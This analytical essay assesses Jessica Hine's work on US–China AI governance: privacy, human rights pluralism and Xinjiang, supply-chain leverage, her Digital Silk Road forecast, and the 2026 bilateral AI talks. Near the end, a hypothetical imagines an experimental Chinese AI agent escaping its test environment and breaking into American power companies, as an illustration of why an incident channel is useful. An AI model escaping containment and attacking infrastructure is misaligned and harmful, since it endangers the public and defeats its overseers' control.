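Privacy is her main example. China and the United States have both endorsed the G20's 2019 AI principles, and they can easily agree that privacy matters, but they disagree about who may look at the data. Widespread government surveillance violates Western notions of privacy, whereas the Chinese conception gives the government more freedom to use personal data. Hine notes that values often turn from thin to thick when they are implemented. An engineer designing a camera network, for example, has to know whether the police may search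 the footage without a warrant, and a rule that answers this will satisfy only one side.

She thinks agreement is easier on some other points, including that AI should not threaten humanity's existence and that foundation models should not interfere with a country's political stability. The first is a good candidate, because extinction would mean the same thing in both countries. On the second, the two countries agree much less than they appear to, because an American official may have in mind fake videos before an election, while a Chinese official may also have in mind true criticism of the Party.

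The best evidence on how far the two sides' concerns overlap is *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). They compared 44 American and Chinese documents, from companies as well as governments, and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was strong or moderate on several topics, including algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems, but weak on privacy, which fits Hine's choice of privacy as an example. Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, Hine's current employer, but the paper came out before Hine moved there and most of its authors work elsewhere.

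The United States and China can share a concern without agreeing on a rule. Chinese regulators require companies to file details of certain algorithms with the CAC, which makes the algorithms more transparent to the state. Americans who ask for transparency more often want it for users, researchers or the public. A comparison could count both as concern about transparency. Reliability is a more promising area for agreement. A self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian has failed in the same way in Shenzhen as in San Francisco, and engineers in both cities can use the same test. The overlap is probably thin on terms that concern what a state may do to its citizens, but more substantial where engineering settles what a term means. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) finds a similar pattern. It reports some common ground on transparency, safety and fairness, but also that the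 United States and the EU tend to give priority to individual rights, and China to the interests of society and economic competitiveness.

The American half of the comparison is also outdated, because Siddiqui and colleagues relied partly on Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked before they published.

### Can a human rights framework include China?

In her 2024 paper Hine went further and argued that both systems can fit within a "values-pluralistic human rights framework". An earlier summary of the paper, for a seminar announced as UCLouvain's *AI Governance in the US and China*, has only "human rights framework". The added adjective changes the claim a good deal, because a single fixed reading of every right would exclude much of what the Chinese state does. Some readings must still be fixed for the framework to exclude anything. Given the pluralism of her other work,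 her claim is that rights can supply the fixed values while each country interprets the rest.

This idea has some merit. Chang Peng-chun, a Chinese diplomat and philosopher, helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and brought Confucian ideas into the discussions. The United States has since ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights, while China has done the reverse. An agreement that let each country emphasise different rights would be close to the existing situation.

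Hine herself raises the hardest objection to pluralism, which is that it can excuse abuse. In a 2022 position paper, China's foreign ministry asked the world to fully respect the "principles and practices" of different countries' AI governance. Hine warns that such language could give governments "moral cover" to abuse AI as they see fit, and that the more countries endorse it, the more pressure the West will face to stop criticising China.

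She does not extend that tolerance to Xinjiang. In 2022 she and Floridi wrote that oppression based on ethnicity "must be condemned", and that no interpretation of human values, however generous, could allow the mass surveillance and detention of minorities. In her later essay, she calls human rights abuse a reasonable red line for American cooperation. Her pluralism therefore has a limit, and it would be unfair to call her a relativist. But she needs to say what sets the limit, and who enforces it when a government denies having crossed it.

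The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom raises the same question about ethical pluralism in general, asking what limits the viewpoints it allows. He observes that practically every country, including China, belongs to the United Nations and professes its founding principles. That is a start, but these principles are thin. China also has its own account of human rights. Neagli (2023), in *Bend, Don’t Break*, lists its main elements as sovereignty and non-intervention, the priority of the right to development, and the inseparability of rights from obligations. Officials could use each of these to defend the policy in Xinjiang, by telling foreign critics that it is an internal matter, pointing to economic growth in the region, and saying that the people they detain had failed in their duties to the state.

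Mathias Risse of Harvard University is more pessimistic than Hine about China's digital laws. He notes that China's personal information law resembles Europe's data protection regulation on paper, but argues that the country's digital statutes preserve Party rule. He says the regulatory framework is in tension with human rights, and perhaps fundamentally incompatible with them, but that it could in principle be reformed.

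Hine's claim is easiest to defend if "system" means the way a country regulates companies. Labels on AI-generated video, limits on chatbots for children and consent for facial recognition could all fit within a human rights framework, and some of China's rules protect people better than American rules do. The claim fails if "system" includes everything the Chinese state now does with AI, because a framework that prohibits ethnic profiling and arbitrary detention can't accommodate the policy in Xinjiang without abandoning that red line. China could join such a framework only by changing its conduct, which Hine thinks is improbable because Beijing insists that the region is a national security risk.

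Enforcement would be difficult even if China signed. In August 2022, the UN's human rights office reported that China's detention of Uighurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the report.

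## Does Hine expect the two governments to cooperate, and what has happened since?

Hine has argued for cooperation since 2022 but has usually doubted that it would happen. That year she and Floridi concluded that it was the only coherent option for the two countries but might not happen. Her later essay on China's ethics push was more pessimistic, while her 2025 work found a reason for hope in the two countries' supply chains. She did not predict the formal talks on AI that the governments began in 2026, but her doubts about global governance have proved more accurate.

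### "Democratic values" and low-level engagement

When Hine wrote the essay, probably in late 2023 or early 2024, Biden's officials were building a coalition around "democratic values" with the EU and the G7. She thought this commitment would keep the United States from working with an authoritarian country even if China ended its abuses in Xinjiang, and she called cooperation "highly unlikely". China was calling for global agreement on AI, at least in its rhetoric. Hine reasoned that if the United States was going to refuse to cooperate anyway, China had nothing to lose by building its own coalition.

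AI safety was the one recent exception. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI. Hine described this as a bare minimum of cooperation, and the declaration set no binding rules.

Her own proposal was "low-level engagement without endorsement". It relies on what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a central authority. Hine took the idea from an earlier paper, in which she, Huw Roberts, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi favoured strengthening existing institutions over creating a single new one. American and Chinese engineers already sit on the same international committee for AI standards, for example, and can agree on how to test a system without either government approving of the other or either president losing face. But Hine thought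 even this unlikely, because politicians were fixated on centralised bodies and the United States based its AI policy on countering China.

### Dependence on each other's supply chains

By 2025 Hine had found a reason for the two countries to cooperate even without goodwill. In Australian Outlook she noted that China mines roughly 70% of the world's rare earth minerals and processes 90%, while the American company Nvidia has 92% of the market for GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. China's share of processing matters more than its share of mining, because a country that opens its own mine may still have to send the ore to China. American leverage is less direct, since Nvidia designs its chips but has most of them made in Taiwan.

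Each government can therefore hurt the other's AI industry, and each has something to offer in return for relief. In July 2025 the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip designed to fall within American export limits, after blocking it earlier that year. This was part of a trade deal in which China agreed to loosen its restrictions on rare earth exports. Shortly afterwards, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that called for tighter export controls. Hine and Floridi concluded in their 2025 report that continued cooperation between the two blocs "may remain unavoidable" and might create opportunities to govern AI together.

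The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. Two governments can trade chips for minerals for years without discussing how to test a model or when to withdraw one. Depending on each other also gives each government a reason to become more self-sufficient. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had just moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

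The United States is also organising its supply chains around friendly countries. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to chips, and in November 2026 the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China had used almost the same words in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

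These projects will take years, and Hine's mechanism still works in the meantime. When officials from both countries met in New York in September 2026, the United States was still pressing China over rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The supply chain gives the two governments a reason to keep meeting, but that reason weakens each time either government finds another supplier.

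### The forecast about the Digital Silk Road

Hine's most precise prediction was about China alone. In her essay, she gave a 70% chance that within two years China would tie AI ethics into the Digital Silk Road and release a "highly influential" ethics framework aimed at developing countries.

Hine reasoned that China wanted to lead the world in developing AI, making policy, setting standards and defining ethics, and had done least on ethics. Its existing ethical norms were domestic and predated the boom in generative AI, so it would probably need a new document. Countries on the Digital Silk Road had already accepted Chinese money, technology and technical standards, and might accept its ethical principles too. She thought China was supplying surveillance technology because client governments wanted it, not imposing it on them as critics often claim. She put the probability no higher than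 70% because China might not want to provoke the United States.

In July 2025, a few days after the American plan, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. It was less specific than the American plan and had a very different audience. The Trump administration wanted American technological dominance and intended to work mainly with allies. China proposed to build global governance through the UN, create an international framework for AI safety, and help developing countries design, use and govern AI.

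Hine was therefore right that a new document for developing countries would appear within two years. She had also guessed that China might market it under the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the plan does build on that initiative. But it is more a plan for governance and development than a code of ethics, and there is no good evidence that China distributed it through the Digital Silk Road. When Hine wrote about the plan in Australian Outlook, she connected it with the UN and did not mention the Digital Silk Road.

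Its influence came late. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the time of the plan, but 29 countries signed the founding agreement only in July 2026, at least several months after Hine's two years had run out. By the essay's figures, that is more than the 17 countries that had officially joined the Digital Silk Road, but only about a fifth of the 138 that took part in the wider Belt and Road programme. WAICO is a real coalition, though nobody can yet say how much its members will change their own rules.

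The forecast failed if read strictly, because it required an influential ethics framework, tied to the Digital Silk Road, within two years. At the end of the essay, Hine stated it more loosely, predicting that China would use the Digital Silk Road to release an "AI governance framework" aimed at developing countries. That version doesn't require the framework to be about ethics and is closer to what happened. But Hine agreed with scholars who regard the Digital Silk Road as more of a slogan than a strategy, and if almost any Chinese digital project abroad can carry the slogan, it is hard to say what would have proved the looser version wrong.

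The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Hine scores 0.49 on the strict reading and 0.09 if a generous judge counts the forecast as fulfilled. A forecaster who had said 50% would score 0.25 either way. We can learn little about her judgement in general from one forecast, but 70% was high for a prediction with so many parts. A new document had to appear on time, address developing countries, spread along the Digital Silk Road and become influential. If these were independent, each would have needed a probability of about 91% for all four to reach 70%. They are probably linked, which lowers the figure somewhat, but she seems to have been more confident about the details than the evidence justified.

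She also expected such a framework to deepen the division between China and the West by provoking the United States to compete harder for developing countries. The competition did intensify, but not in the order she expected. The American plan appeared before the Chinese one, and according to Hine and Floridi, the United States was already using it to seek an "AI alliance" against what Washington saw as Chinese coalition-building.

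### The talks of 2024 and 2026

The two governments held one official dialogue on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

That changed when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi Jinping to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

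A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Neither government wants a criminal group to have such a model. Around the time of the visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing and argued that only China and the United States could lead an effective global response.

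The evidence that Mythos caused the agreement is circumstantial and mainly concerns the US government. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for renewed official talks, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, so Chinese interest predated the model. The Trump administration had more to reconsider, and in the same period it also softened its opposition to government oversight of new models at home.

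Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

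*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differed slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version used the name "AI Dialogue" and the wording "in November 2026".

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, officials hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin said the next round was still set for that month. By early December, neither government had publicly confirmed that it had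 taken place.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced what may be the most important result so far, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described it as covering "any military decisions" and as covering major military operations. Only the broader version could rule out air defences that fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react. Until the governments publish a text, it is safer to assume the narrower one.

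These results go further than Hine's essay suggested. She imagined quiet cooperation in minor institutions, but the talks came out of presidential summits. One reason may be that the obstacle she identified has shrunk. Trump's officials talk much more about dominance than about democratic values, and a government that wants to win a race has fewer principled reasons to avoid its rival than one that wants to unite democracies against it.

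Hine's 2025 forecast was narrower, and it has been right so far. She wrote that it was "doubtful" the Trump administration would agree to substantive discussions of global AI governance. A dialogue between two countries doesn't qualify, because it creates no duties for other countries and gives them no say. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. China doesn't treat the dialogue as a substitute for global governance either. Asked in September whether it was a sufficient framework, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

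### Safety, trade or values?

Hine's work offers three explanations for cooperation: shared safety risks, dependence on each other's supply chains, and value pluralism. Shared risk fits the 2026 talks best. The two governments discussed keeping dangerous models from criminals, warning each other of incidents, and keeping humans in charge of weapons, which would all guard against harms that neither government wants. These measures resemble the Bletchley exception more than anything else she described.

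Supply chains explain why AI came up in economic talks, but trade does not seem to be the main force behind progress on AI safety. Economic officials led the New York talks, which covered tariffs, minerals and AI together, and a trade truce made it easier to meet at all. If trade were the main force, progress on safety would probably have come with concessions on chips, but in November Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the same week that the presidents reached their understanding on military AI. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding, and also maintained that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

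The AI talks may still collapse if trade relations do. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the summit, and that the leaders left the future of the tariff truce to another meeting in mid-December.

Value pluralism explains the least. Chinese officials use similar language when they speak of respect and reciprocity, but neither government has had to accept the other's idea of privacy or free expression to agree on an incident channel. Pluralism would matter more if the talks turned to subjects such as surveillance or political content, which both sides have so far had good reason to avoid.

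### The case against engagement

Critics of engagement have two serious arguments. The first is that the talks mainly benefit Beijing, because they let China appear to be a responsible leader while it builds its own coalition and keeps its domestic policies unchanged. Much of the material for this argument is in Hine's essay. She expected China to use AI ethics for soft power and warned that its appeals for tolerance could become an excuse for abuse. She also conceded that "constructive engagement" had historically failed to change authoritarian governments, but added that sanctions weren't changing China either.

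This objection is strong against agreements in which the two governments praise each other's principles, but weaker against an exchange of warnings, which neither has to present as approval. Refusing to talk also has a drawback. Hine argued in 2025 that China's plan had left the United States to choose between engaging and looking obstructive. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials say safety talks offer valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The Chinese side can learn about America in the same way, so each government has to decide how much to reveal.

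Verification is harder, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether an officer or a program chose the target, and a software update could remove the officer from that decision overnight. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has the same problem, and it came with no inspections. An incident channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

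Several Chinese scholars accept that a broad agreement is out of reach, according to summaries of their views by aisafetychina. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety testing, rehearsals for an AI emergency, and shared terminology. Her colleague Sun Chenghao thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is also unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on specific red lines and then bring in Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept compliance rules that the United States wrote alone. These scholars don't speak for the government and have a professional interest in cooperation, but their proposals are modest enough to judge on their merits.

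Some of them don't need much trust. Xiao warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose an experimental Chinese agent escaped its test environment and began breaking into American power companies. Beijing would have a strong interest in telling Washington that this was an accident, and Washington could check part of the story by watching whether the agent behaved as described. A government has less incentive to give a warning that would expose a secret weapon or an embarrassing failure, so the channel will probably carry fewer alerts than it should. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for the two governments to talk regularly before a crisis, since officials who already know each other are more likely to call each other when one comes.

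Rules that apply before a model's release would prevent more harm but are harder to agree on. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. The US government currently relies on voluntary oversight at that stage, and it would have to ask more of its own companies before it could credibly ask the same of China's.
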